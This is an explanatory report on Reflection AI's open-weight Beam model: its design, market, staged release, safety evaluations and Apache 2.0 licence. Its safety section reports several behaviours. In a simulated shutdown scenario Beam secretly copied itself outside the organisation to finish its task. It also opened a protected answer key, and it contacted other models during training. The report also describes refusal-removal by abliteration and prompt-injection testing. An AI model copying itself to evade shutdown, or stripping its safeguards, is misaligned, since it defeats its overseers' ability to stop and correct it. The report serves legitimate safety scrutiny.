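# The October 2026 release of Reflection AI's Beam: open weights, licence and enterprise launch partners

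## Reflection AI and the model it released

Beam is a large language model from Reflection AI, a startup in New York City that had never before released a model of its own. Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and on 16 October put its weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Beam's licence, Apache 2.0, is permissive and allows commercial use.

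The release interested businesses because they cannot download most of the leading American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly sell access to models that run on the vendor's servers. A company can download Beam, run it on its own or rented machines, and retrain it on its own data. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reported that large enterprises are moving towards downloadable models to gain control over costs and data security, even though many of these models perform worse than closed ones. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026), Reflection built Beam for such customers, particularly for coding and agents (programs in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions).

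Beam had American competitors. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta had released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, the day before. VentureBeat reported that the San Francisco lab Arcee had earlier published a 399-billion-parameter model, also under Apache 2.0. But there were still few American models to choose from, and most of the strongest downloadable models came from China.

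### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often a word or part of one. Training finds the model's weights, and inference means running the trained model to produce output. The developer pays for training, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. A company that uses a model heavily therefore cares about how much computing each token takes and how many tokens a task needs.

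The developer keeps the weights of a closed model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, even if the developer publishes nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can see what went into it and could in principle repeat the work.

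Beam is open-weight. In October 2025, Reflection planned to publish the weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines private, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* (2025). It ended up releasing somewhat more. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists code templates for customising the model and tools for measuring how customisation affects its abilities and safeguards, but not the training data. Many news reports call Beam "open source", a common usage that blurs the difference between releasing a model's weights and also releasing its training data. Some buyers will care about that difference. A bank that downloads Beam can test its behaviour thoroughly, but it cannot trace a given behaviour back to the documents behind it.

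### Size and design

EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026) reports that Beam's model card, the technical summary published with the model, lists 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Most news coverage rounds these to 501 billion and 23 billion.

The two figures differ because Beam is a mixture of experts. This design divides much of the network into many smaller subnetworks, called "experts", and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. In Beam, each token passes through a little under 5% of the parameters. OpenAI used the same design for the open-weight models it released in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

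Beam's mixture-of-experts design saves computation. The computation for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, so Beam needs roughly as much per token as an ordinary model with 23 billion parameters. The design does not save memory in the same way. The next token may need different experts, so the operator normally has to keep all 501 billion parameters loaded.

Beam works with text only. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, holds up to one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. The model card gives this figure, as did Constantin (2026) in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* on the day of the announcement, though one early summary of the release put the limit at 256,000 tokens.

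Beam is a mid-sized model by the standards of late 2026. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection compared Beam with Chinese models including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has about 250 billion more parameters than Beam, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that models of Beam's size are the workhorses of the field and generate the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

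### Why some buyers want an alternative to Chinese models

Chinese developers also lead OpenRouter's usage rankings for open models. When Forlini looked at them in early October, the most used open models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent, and Nvidia was the highest-ranked American company. The rankings measure popularity, not quality, but Olson (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that the most powerful open-weight models are almost all Chinese.

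Marshall describes many US firms as already embracing Chinese open models because they cost less, and VentureBeat reported that Nvidia and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had released their own variants of Chinese models. The market for Beam is therefore largely the group that Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, describe as Western companies and governments that do not want to use Chinese models, or cannot.

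Olson names banks and the Pentagon as examples and gives security as their reason. eWeek adds possible legal complications, but neither goes into detail. A model that a bank runs on its own isolated servers does not send the bank's data to the company that trained it, wherever that company is, so the most familiar security worry does not apply. The remaining worry is that the developer might have trained the model, on purpose or by accident, to write insecure code in certain circumstances or to slant its answers on certain subjects. Nobody can rule this out by reading through the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up the model.

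Beam's American origin does not remove that problem, because its weights are just as hard to read. But Reflection AI is a US company, answerable to US courts and regulators, and a bank or a government department can sign a contract with it. That may well be enough for an institution that has to justify its choice of supplier to an auditor.

Reflection argues in its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, that open systems are safer because more researchers can inspect them and find their weaknesses. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the open weights of DeepSeek or Z.ai. If inspection were enough, a buyer would have little security reason to prefer Beam.

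Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, called DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models a "wake-up call" in 2025 and warned that without a response the global standard for AI would come from outside America. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly welcomed the company's plans.

Customers who rely on closed American models also risk losing access if the supplier withdraws them. Anthropic shut down access to its most powerful models in 2026 after the Trump administration threatened to block foreign nationals from using them, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. A Reflection spokesperson cited "recent events" as evidence that depending only on closed models is dangerous. Nobody can switch off a copy of the weights that a customer already holds. The supply of Chinese open models is also uncertain because some Chinese companies have begun to move back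 towards proprietary models, as VentureBeat observed.

It is hard to say how much money is behind this demand. Open-weight models have at times made up the majority of usage on platforms that serve many models, but AI executives and analysts told Olson that they account for only a small share of corporate use, where far more money is spent. This could mean that cautious companies have been waiting for a supplier they trust. It could equally mean that companies with money to spend prefer the better performance of closed models, in which case a new American open model changes little. The forecasting firm FutureSearch reports that Beam entered an independent index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in tenth place among open-weight models, so its performance does not settle the question.

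### From coding agents to Beam

Laskin and Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024. Both came from Google DeepMind, where Laskin had led reward modelling (building the scoring systems that guide a model's training) for Gemini, and Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. The company spent its first year working privately on autonomous coding agents rather than an open model. It launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million from investors and a valuation of about $545 million. eWeek was probably counting from this launch when it gave the company's age as seven months in October 2025. According to FutureSearch, Reflection's coding agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models.

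In October 2025 Reflection, which then had about 60 employees, changed course. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, with Nvidia among the investors, and presented itself as the American answer to DeepSeek. It promised to release a frontier language model the following year, trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and expected its revenue to come from large enterprises and from governments that want to control their own AI systems.

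Anyone may download the weights for free, so the company needs something else to sell. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising an interview with Laskin, compares the plan to that of Red Hat, which built a business on support for free software. Reflection would sell tools and services for testing and adapting models and building agents on them. Laskin saw two kinds of customer: those for whom closed models work well but are too expensive, and those with specialised data that closed models were not trained on. By October 2026 the company was describing its larger goal as an "AI factory", a package that lets an institution combine Reflection's models with its own data and computing power. According to Olson, some hedge funds and trading firms are keen to build such systems on closely guarded data, and Reflection has begun to test the idea with the Shinsegae Group in South Korea.

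The latest funding round dates from March 2026. Laskin told CNBC in April that the company was worth $25 billion, and most press reports repeat that number, but others give about $27.5 billion. Both figures fit FutureSearch's record of a round of roughly $2.5 billion at a "pre-money" valuation of $25 billion, which is the company's value before the new investment. Adding that investment gives about $27.5 billion. The three funding announcements total about $4.6 billion.

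Much of that will go on computing. In June 2026 Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, a deal that the press valued at $6.3 billion, and in July it added a $1 billion agreement with the cloud provider Nebius. The SpaceX figure assumes that the deal runs its full term, with Reflection paying $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, under the terms that Axios reported. But either side may end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the firm commitment could be as little as six months' rent, or about $900 million.

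Even so, the rent is high for a company of this size. All the money Reflection is known to have raised would cover about 31 months of it, with nothing left for salaries or for Nebius. Sales are unlikely to cover the rent soon. FutureSearch forecasts annualised revenue of $60 million at the end of 2027, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. This is one forecaster's very uncertain estimate, but even the top of the range is far below the $1.8 billion a year due to SpaceX alone. Reflection has agreements to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, both from May 2026. FutureSearch describes these, along with the Korean project, as memoranda without prices.

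Reflection first aimed to release the model in early 2026, missed that date, and from February onwards said only that it would come later in the year. By August it had still published nothing, and FutureSearch put the most likely date in January 2027, partly because the SpaceX chips had only become available in June. That seemed to leave too little time to train a large model from scratch and then refine it, but Reflection released the model in October. By its own account, the initial training took less than four weeks and the main refining stage took another four. The company had also grown to around 230 people by July.

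Reflection may be preparing a larger model than Beam. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the company planned a first model for 2026 and a bigger version for early 2027. Laskin has compared building models to building rockets, where the big ones take time.

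## From waitlist to download: the staged release and its safety checks

Reflection released Beam in two steps, eleven days apart. Axios reported on Sunday, 4 October, that the launch was close. The next day Reflection published a blog post with benchmark scores, an account of the training and a waitlist for early access. The company promised to release the weights and developer tools later in the month. Pogorelec reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) that Reflection would publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights. The company also planned to open-source the safety tests it had built for its own use.

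From 5 October a select group from the waitlist could send prompts to an early version, presumably on servers that Reflection controlled, since nobody else had the weights. Constantin pointed out that all of Beam's scores came from Reflection and that The Next Web had not verified them. The scores for competing models in Reflection's table came from Artificial Analysis and a second outside firm, DataCurve. Artificial Analysis also had early access to Beam. Its early indications, which Marshall quotes, were about efficiency rather than safety, and they led it to expect Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models at its level of ability.

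On 16 October, Reflection released the weights on Hugging Face, and anyone with enough hardware could run the model. Others could use Reflection's hosted service, which was free during a public beta and had no price yet. Outsiders could now rerun the benchmarks on a fixed copy, measure what the model costs to run, and retrain it to see how its behaviour changed. They still could not check most of Reflection's claims about the training, such as the figure of 23.8 trillion tokens of text, because the company did not release the training data.

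Not everything promised on 5 October came with the weights.

| Item | Promise of 5 October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Later in October | Out on 16 October |
| Developer tools | Later in October | Out on 16 October, with more training recipes due within days |
| Technical report with safety results | Together with the weights | Dated November 2026 |
| Reflection's own safety tests | Open-source release | Still to come in the November report; Artificial Analysis apparently using a version by 1 December |

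The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs to more than 150 pages and covers data, training, infrastructure, evaluation and safety. But it is dated at least two weeks after the release, and Deutscher, who went through what Reflection published on 16 October, mentions no such document. Unless an earlier version circulated, people who downloaded Beam on the first day could not have read the detailed safety results first.

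### Why the order matters

If somebody finds a way to extract dangerous instructions from Beam, Reflection can add a filter to its hosted service, retrain the model or take it offline, and the fix reaches every user of that service at once. It cannot change copies that other people hold. Reflection could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, but the old copies would still work.

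On 5 October, Beam was still in final red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Reflection had until 16 October to act on any findings in a way that would reach every user.

The safeguards inside a downloaded model are also easier to remove than those around a hosted one. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is learned and stored in its weights, so someone who can edit the weights can change it. One common technique, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and alters the weights to suppress it. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had posted publicly. They had an OpenAI model spend 12 hours trying to train safe behaviour back in, on a server with a single graphics card. Such retraining can only repair a copy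 if its owner wants to restore the safeguards. Beam is about forty times the size of that Gemma model and would take much more hardware to alter, though far less than it took to train.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections those include. It runs open-weight models locally without a separate safety filter, since a determined attacker would do the same.

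Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A bank that retrains Beam on its own documents might find that the model refuses less often than before. Reflection released measuring tools with the weights so that the bank can compare its version with the original before using it. These tools don't prevent anyone from removing the safeguards deliberately.

### The second model

Constantin and Pogorelec both mentioned in early October that Reflection had trained a second model for safety. Reflection used it only as a teacher during Beam's training, so it does not screen requests to Beam. What Beam learned from it is now part of Beam's weights.

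The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection developed two versions of the model it had first trained on general text. One went through a very large course of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded according to the results, and became the teacher for coding and other work. The other became the teacher for safety and alignment. Reflection then combined the two by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. In the variant it used, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its choice of each token closer to what the relevant teacher would have chosen.

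The safety teacher first learned from examples. Reflection gave a model its written safety policy and a request, had it produce several reasoned answers, and threw out those that helped with something harmful or refused something harmless. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The teacher then trained on these examples without seeing the policy, so it had to learn to reason about safety by itself. Reflection repeated the process in rounds, each time adding the prompts that the previous version had failed on. Some examples begin in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong, so that the model learns to stop even after it appears to have cooperated.

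In the reinforcement learning that followed, an automated judge scored the teacher's answers to a mixture of five harmful requests for every harmless one. This training made the teacher refuse more requests of both kinds. Compared with the first stage, in which it learned from examples, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then reversed most of both changes, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. These figures imply that the finished Beam refuses only about 3.5% more harmful requests than the teacher did after the first stage, and answers slightly fewer harmless ones.

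The contents of the training data matter more when anyone can modify the model, because it is easier to remove a model's refusals than to add knowledge it never had. Reflection did less in this area. It filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and it says it kept exploit collections and malware source code out of the training data. But it leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models, and it describes no filter aimed at dangerous biology.

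### What Reflection's tests found

On Reflection's own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* presents this as a good balance for an open-weight model because none of the models it compared did better on both measures.

Beam did less well on a biology test that Reflection had not designed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from a member of the public, and Beam refused 64.6% of them. This was still the second-best result among 13 open models, behind Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1%, and only one other model scored above 36%. Beam never refused, however, when Reflection had it work as an agent redesigning DNA sequences to evade DNA suppliers' screening. Its attempts were mostly poor, averaging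 27.9%, though the best of three tries on each sequence averaged 51.6%.

Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four of the categories it considers most serious: biological weapons, chemical weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. Under the Open Safety Framework, which Reflection applied, this means that releasing the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models that people can already download. A model with dangerous knowledge can still receive this rating. The comparison is sensible because an attacker will use the best tool available, which is seldom Beam. But every new release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of developers could each truthfully report a negligible contribution while the capabilities available to everyone kept growing.

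Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models. Expert biologists who answered questions in their own specialities had a median below 31%, and all 13 models beat them. Four other models were within one percentage point of Beam, so its release adds almost nothing to the considerable knowledge already available from open models. The test consists only of questions about laboratory work, so a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through it.

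Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten had help from Beam and ten from the Chinese model Kimi K3, and no one did any laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, with most of the gap due to one Kimi user who scored 56. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to support that conclusion, especially when one of them did far better than the rest. If a model helped one novice in twenty to make real progress, a group of ten would more often than not include no such novice.

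Reflection tested Beam's hacking ability with 50 challenges from the security firm Irregular, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It solved more of the hard ones than all but one of its competitors, but failed the single expert-level challenge. It did better than every other Western open model but worse than the leading open models, so its "Limited" rating here rests on stronger Chinese systems already being available. Reflection concedes that a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, could raise the score substantially. The harness Reflection used was not designed for security work, and attackers can build their own.

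To test for loss of control, Reflection had another AI system invent a simulated workplace in which Beam had a job to do and could weaken some control over itself but was not forced to. The tests covered 16 scenarios, with 20 runs each. Beam never resisted being shut down or interfered with oversight. In about a tenth of the runs that tested for tampering with evaluations, it opened a protected answer key, but it had already worked out its answers and did not change them.

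In one scenario, however, Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish its task. It began copying itself to a workspace outside the organisation so that the copy could finish the job, and it told no one. Its reasoning usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed. Reflection reports a rate of 0.3 for such behaviour, averaged over three scenarios, and describes Beam's rates as low. But all the violations came from this one scenario. With 20 runs per scenario, a rate of 0.3 means 18 violations in 60 runs. Unless Reflection discarded many runs as invalid, Beam must have tried to copy itself in nearly all 20 runs of the shutdown scenario.

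There are reasons not to overstate this result. Beam's stated aim was to finish the work, not to survive, and some of the other models scored zero only because they failed to notice that the shutdown would interrupt them. The copying also happened in a simulation, and elsewhere it would have had to get past real security. Still, a company planning to give Beam long tasks on its own servers would want to know about the copying, and would be wise to make it impossible rather than rely on the model not to try.

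### Outside testers and the White House exemption

Several outside organisations contributed to Beam's testing, but often did not run the tests themselves. SecureBio wrote most of the biology tests and Irregular supplied the 50 hacking challenges; Reflection ran both sets. The firm Nemesys Insights drew up the marking scheme for the influenza trial with help from two outside specialists.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also has a chapter on third-party assessments before release, including a separate cyber evaluation by Irregular and several tests by the security company Gray Swan. One of Gray Swan's tests covered "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the attacks that Reflection used to train Beam's safety teacher. A model is likely to do better against attackers whose methods were used in its training,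 though this does not invalidate Gray Swan's tests.

One outside test was still running when the report came out. Andon Labs, which studies how models behave when they operate independently, has put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Beam chooses suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, while Andon Labs caps its spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. The test is meant to show whether Beam tries to deceive people or get around controls in a real setting, but the findings can't change the weights that people have already downloaded.

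There is no sign that a government body tested Beam before its release. The headings of the chapter on third-party assessments name only Gray Swan and Irregular, and Reflection's agreements with the Department of Energy and the Department of War are about supplying models. FutureSearch records that the White House finalised an exemption of open-weight models from security review in August 2026. On that account, Reflection could apparently decide without anyone's permission when Beam was safe enough to publish, and the "Limited" ratings were its own judgement.

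The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a government that reviews any models before release has most reason to review those that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The better argument for it is about competition, since reviews would delay American open models but not the Chinese ones, which American users can download anyway. That argument has some force for Beam, which mostly trails the best Chinese models, but it would have much less for an American open model that was clearly ahead of everything else available.

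### Scrutiny and monitoring

The self-copying result shows how the outside inspection that Reflection favours could work. Anyone with suitable hardware can now rebuild the scenario, run it hundreds of times on exactly the same model, and look at Beam's internal activity while it decides. Researchers who study a closed model through its developer's service usually cannot see inside it, and the developer may change it halfway through their work. Publishing Reflection's own safety tests would also let others check the 88.9% figure. This may already be possible, because the index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December includes a test, listed as public, called Iris Safety-AA, which was evidently adapted from Reflection's suite. Reflection is also one of the index's supporting partners.

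However, finding a flaw in Beam does not repair the copies people already run, though it can help improve the next model and alert those people to the problem.

Open release also prevents Reflection from seeing how people use Beam on private servers. A company that hosts a model can notice when one account asks for help with hundreds of break-ins, and can close that account. When Beam runs on a private server, any monitoring is up to whoever runs the copy. This privacy is the main attraction for a bank with confidential data, and it benefits a criminal group in the same way. Pogorelec advised operators to log what Beam does before they give it network access, because during training it had begun sending questions to other companies' language models once it could reach the web.

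Reflection controls access to another of its products more tightly. In November it launched Laser, a tool that uses AI agents to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems. According to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*, only vetted security teams can use it, through what the company calls a Trusted Access Program. This is consistent with Beam's open release if Laser is much more capable than Beam with an ordinary harness. But it suggests that above some level of hacking ability, Reflection prefers to know who its users are, and it cannot identify the people who have downloaded Beam.

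## What was released and what the licence allows

On 16 October Reflection published Beam's weights, the software needed to run the model and tools for retraining it. The software turns text into a form the model can process, carries out the calculations in the right order and turns the results back into text. Most of the items below appear in Deutscher's account of the release.

| Item | Purpose |
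|---|---|
| Weights in three number formats | The model itself, in a standard version and in smaller, quantized ones that store each number with fewer bits |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the tokens that Beam learned to read, and turns its output back into text |
| Reference implementation | Carries out Beam's calculations correctly, so that developers can check faster versions against it |
| Drafter model | A small model that proposes text for Beam to check, which makes output cheaper to produce |
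| Serving configurations | Settings for several popular serving engines, the programs that run a model efficiently for its users |
| Fused kernels | Code that combines several calculations into one operation to save time |
| Mirror CLI | The harness in which Reflection trained Beam |
| Fine-tuning recipes | Code templates for training Beam further on a company's own examples |
| Evaluation tools | Measure how further training has changed Beam's abilities and safeguards |
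| Self-distillation recipes | Promised for later: templates for training Beam on its own output |

Engineers outside Reflection could have made some of these items. Adapting a new model to a serving engine can take a lot of work, as Deutscher points out, but a capable team could do it with the weights and the reference implementation. The ready-made configurations spare each customer that work. They also make it less likely that someone sets Beam up wrongly and blames the model for poor results.

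Mirror CLI is a command-line interface, a program that people control by typing, and nobody could have reconstructed it from the weights. During training, Beam had to learn to use the harness's tools, including how to phrase commands and interpret error messages. Another harness may name its tools differently or return results in another format, which can make a model fail at tasks it could otherwise solve. A company can still connect Beam to the coding tools its programmers already use, and it can use Mirror CLI to check whether a disappointing result comes from the model or from the connection.

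The self-distillation recipes were not ready on 16 October. Deutscher reported that Reflection would release them in the following days and planned to contribute some of what it had learned to existing open-source AI tools. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output instead of a stronger model's. One common version gives the model help with a question, such as a relevant document, then trains it to answer equally well without that help. A bank could teach Beam its internal procedures this way without showing them to another company's model. The bank would also avoid OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on using their models' output to build competing models.

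### What Reflection kept back

As planned in 2025, Reflection did not release the training data or the code for the full training run. According to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*, the purpose of the plan was to sell AI systems to enterprises and governments. Withholding the data and code makes commercial sense because they would give competitors, who can already copy Beam, a head start on its successor. Publishing the data would also carry a legal risk, because authors and publishers could search it for their own work.

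The fine-tuning recipes start from the finished model, so developers can use them to change Beam's behaviour but not to find out how it acquired its original behaviour.

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi made a fuller release a month before Beam, publishing K2 Horizon with its training data, code and logs. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes an earlier model built on the same principle, which the institute called "360-open".

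Few organisations could repeat the training of a model like Beam even if they had everything else they needed, since it took several thousand high-end graphics cards, according to Deutscher. But much of the value of open data lies in cheaper work. If a model does suspiciously well on a benchmark, researchers with the training data can search it for the benchmark's answers. A government department worried about planted material can search for that too, if it knows roughly what to look for. Training logs help researchers find when a fault first appeared. With Beam, outsiders have to rely on what Reflection tells them about these things or infer what they can from the finished model.

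Fully open models have so far been weaker than the leading alternatives. The K2 Team called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model of its time and a rival to the leading open-weight models of its size. It reported that K2-V2 beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B but only came close to Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had released both Qwen models months earlier, and neither matched the best closed models. Openness may not be the cause, since the university institute behind K2-V2 also has less money for computing than the largest companies. Still, a buyer who insists on seeing the training data has fewer and generally weaker models to choose from.

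Reflection documented its training data better than some American competitors did. Its technical report explains how the company prepared and filtered its text, though nobody outside the company can check the explanation against the data. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco startup, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, under Apache 2.0 in July 2026, and Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation.

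### Apache 2.0, clause by clause

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees many widely used open-source programs, published version 2.0 of its licence in 2004. It wrote the licence for software, long before companies began releasing language models. Because of the licence's age, the legal departments of most large companies already know it and can approve it quickly.

The licence's central clause grants everyone a copyright licence to copy and modify the work, and to distribute it with or without changes. The grant is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. Reflection, or a company that bought it, could choose stricter terms for its next model but could not take back the rights that people already have in Beam.

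The licence does not limit what people use the work for, how much they earn or how many customers they have. A hedge fund may trade on Beam's output, and a rival laboratory may use that output to train a competing model. The licence does not forbid harmful uses either. If someone uses Beam to break into a hospital's network, the police can act but Reflection cannot claim a breach of licence. Some other developers attach a list of prohibited uses to their weights, which would hardly deter a criminal but might give the developer grounds to act against a careless business.

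Beam's Apache 2.0 licence lets a company keep its improved weights private, so a bank can fine-tune the model on confidential records without having to publish the result. By contrast, "copyleft" licences such as the GNU General Public License require anyone who distributes a modified program to offer the modified source code on the same terms.

A separate clause licenses any Reflection patents that people would necessarily infringe by using Beam as released. Without it, Reflection could sue people for running the model if it held a patent on a technique in Beam, even though they had copyright permission. The clause cannot cover other companies' patents. The patent licence ends for anyone who files a lawsuit claiming that Beam infringes their own patent, even if they sue another Beam user rather than Reflection or bring the claim as a counterclaim. It ends on the day they file, but they keep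 their copyright licence.

Anyone who distributes copies of Beam must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed. If Reflection supplied a NOTICE file, they must also pass on the credits in it. These conditions apply only to distribution, so a company that runs Beam for its own staff does not have to meet them. Distributors may put their own terms on their modifications.

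The licence lets people use Reflection's trademarks only as needed to describe where the model came from. A firm may state that its product builds on Beam by Reflection AI, but it would risk infringing those trademarks if it named the product "Beam Enterprise" and let customers think that Reflection had made it.

Reflection provides Beam without warranty and excludes liability for damage as far as the law allows. If Beam deletes a customer's database, for example, the customer will generally bear the loss. The licence allows others to sell a warranty or support at their own risk, which fits Reflection's plan to earn money from services around a free model.

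The disclaimer also covers claims by third parties, and these may matter more than software faults. Reflection can license only the rights it owns, so if Beam has memorised passages from copyrighted books, Apache 2.0 gives nobody permission to copy them. European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model can be an infringing copy. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. A company that downloads Beam takes on some of this risk and cannot measure it well without seeing the training data. Suppliers of closed models often promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers. A buyer who wants similar protection for Beam would have to negotiate it with Reflection or a hosting company.

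All this applies to the weights, which Marshall confirms are under Apache 2.0. A careful legal department would also check the licence file for each of the other items.

### Meta's stricter terms

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Marshall describes two of these terms. Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and companies with revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Meta to sell hosted access to the model.

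Suppose a hosting firm with $30 million in annual revenue wants to fine-tune each model to write insurance reports and sell online access to the fine-tuned models.

With Beam, the firm can start at once without asking Reflection's permission, and it owes Reflection nothing, whatever it charges its customers. Those customers send requests to the firm's servers and never receive the weights, so the firm is not distributing copies and does not have to pass on the licence. If an insurer later wants to run the modified weights on its own machines, the firm must supply the licence text and notices with them and mark the files it has changed. It may still charge for the weights and set its own terms for its modifications.

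With Muse Spark Open, the firm needs an agreement with Meta before it sells anything, assuming the licence treats a modified version like the original. Marshall describes the threshold as based on the company's revenue, not its earnings from the model, so the firm would need the agreement even if it expected only a few thousand dollars from insurance reports. Meta could ask for a share of the income or refuse. If Meta agreed, the product would still have to carry the label. A firm with $15 million in revenue could start with the label alone, but it would have to approach Meta once its revenue passed $20 million. By then its customers would depend on the product, which would put Meta in a strong bargaining position.

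A bank with billions in revenue could use the same modified model internally without the separate agreement, because it would not be selling access. The clause is aimed at hosting companies, probably because Meta sells access to its Muse models through its own service. Under Apache 2.0, any large cloud provider could offer the same model for less without paying Meta. Meta named seven outside platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, including Together AI and Nebius. Those with revenue above the threshold presumably have agreements.

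Meta does not apply these terms to everything it publishes. In August it released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta may have less to lose with a 30-billion-parameter model, because people can run it on their own computers and a hosting company would earn relatively little from it.

Reflection is preparing a paid service for Beam, and any hosting company may compete with it without asking permission. Reflection has accepted this risk, which Meta avoided. Letting others host Beam should help it spread, which Reflection needs more than Meta does, but it also makes Reflection more dependent on selling things other than access to the model.

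### Whether copyright covers weights at all

Both licences assume that the developer owns rights in the weights that it can license, but it is uncertain whether it does. In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author, and effort alone does not qualify a work for protection. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not use copyright to stop a rival from copying the names and numbers it had compiled for its directory. Reflection's spending on Beam would therefore not be enough to make the weights copyrightable. Its staff chose the data, the design and the rewards, but an optimisation procedure calculated all 501 billion weights.

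Under US law, the case against copyright protection for Beam's weights looks stronger than the case for it. One argument for protection is that weights resemble the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, which copyright covers even though a compiler produced it. But a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and Beam's weights are not a translation of anything Reflection's engineers wrote. A photograph is a better comparison. The camera records the image, but the photographer's choices of subject, angle and light are enough for copyright, and Reflection's staff made choices of this kind when they selected and filtered the training text. However, a photographer's choices are visible in the picture, while it is hard to point to anything in a list of weights that expresses an engineer's idea.

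The answer may differ elsewhere. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 extended copyright to computer-generated works without a human author. EU law protects some databases because of the investment made in them, but only if their makers have sufficient ties to the EU, which would exclude a New York startup.

If copyright does not cover model weights, little would change for Beam's users. They could copy and modify the model without Reflection's permission. They could probably also leave out the notices, because American courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences through copyright, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), and Reflection would have none in the weights. The patent licence would still be useful, and copyright would still cover code that people wrote, such as the reference implementation.

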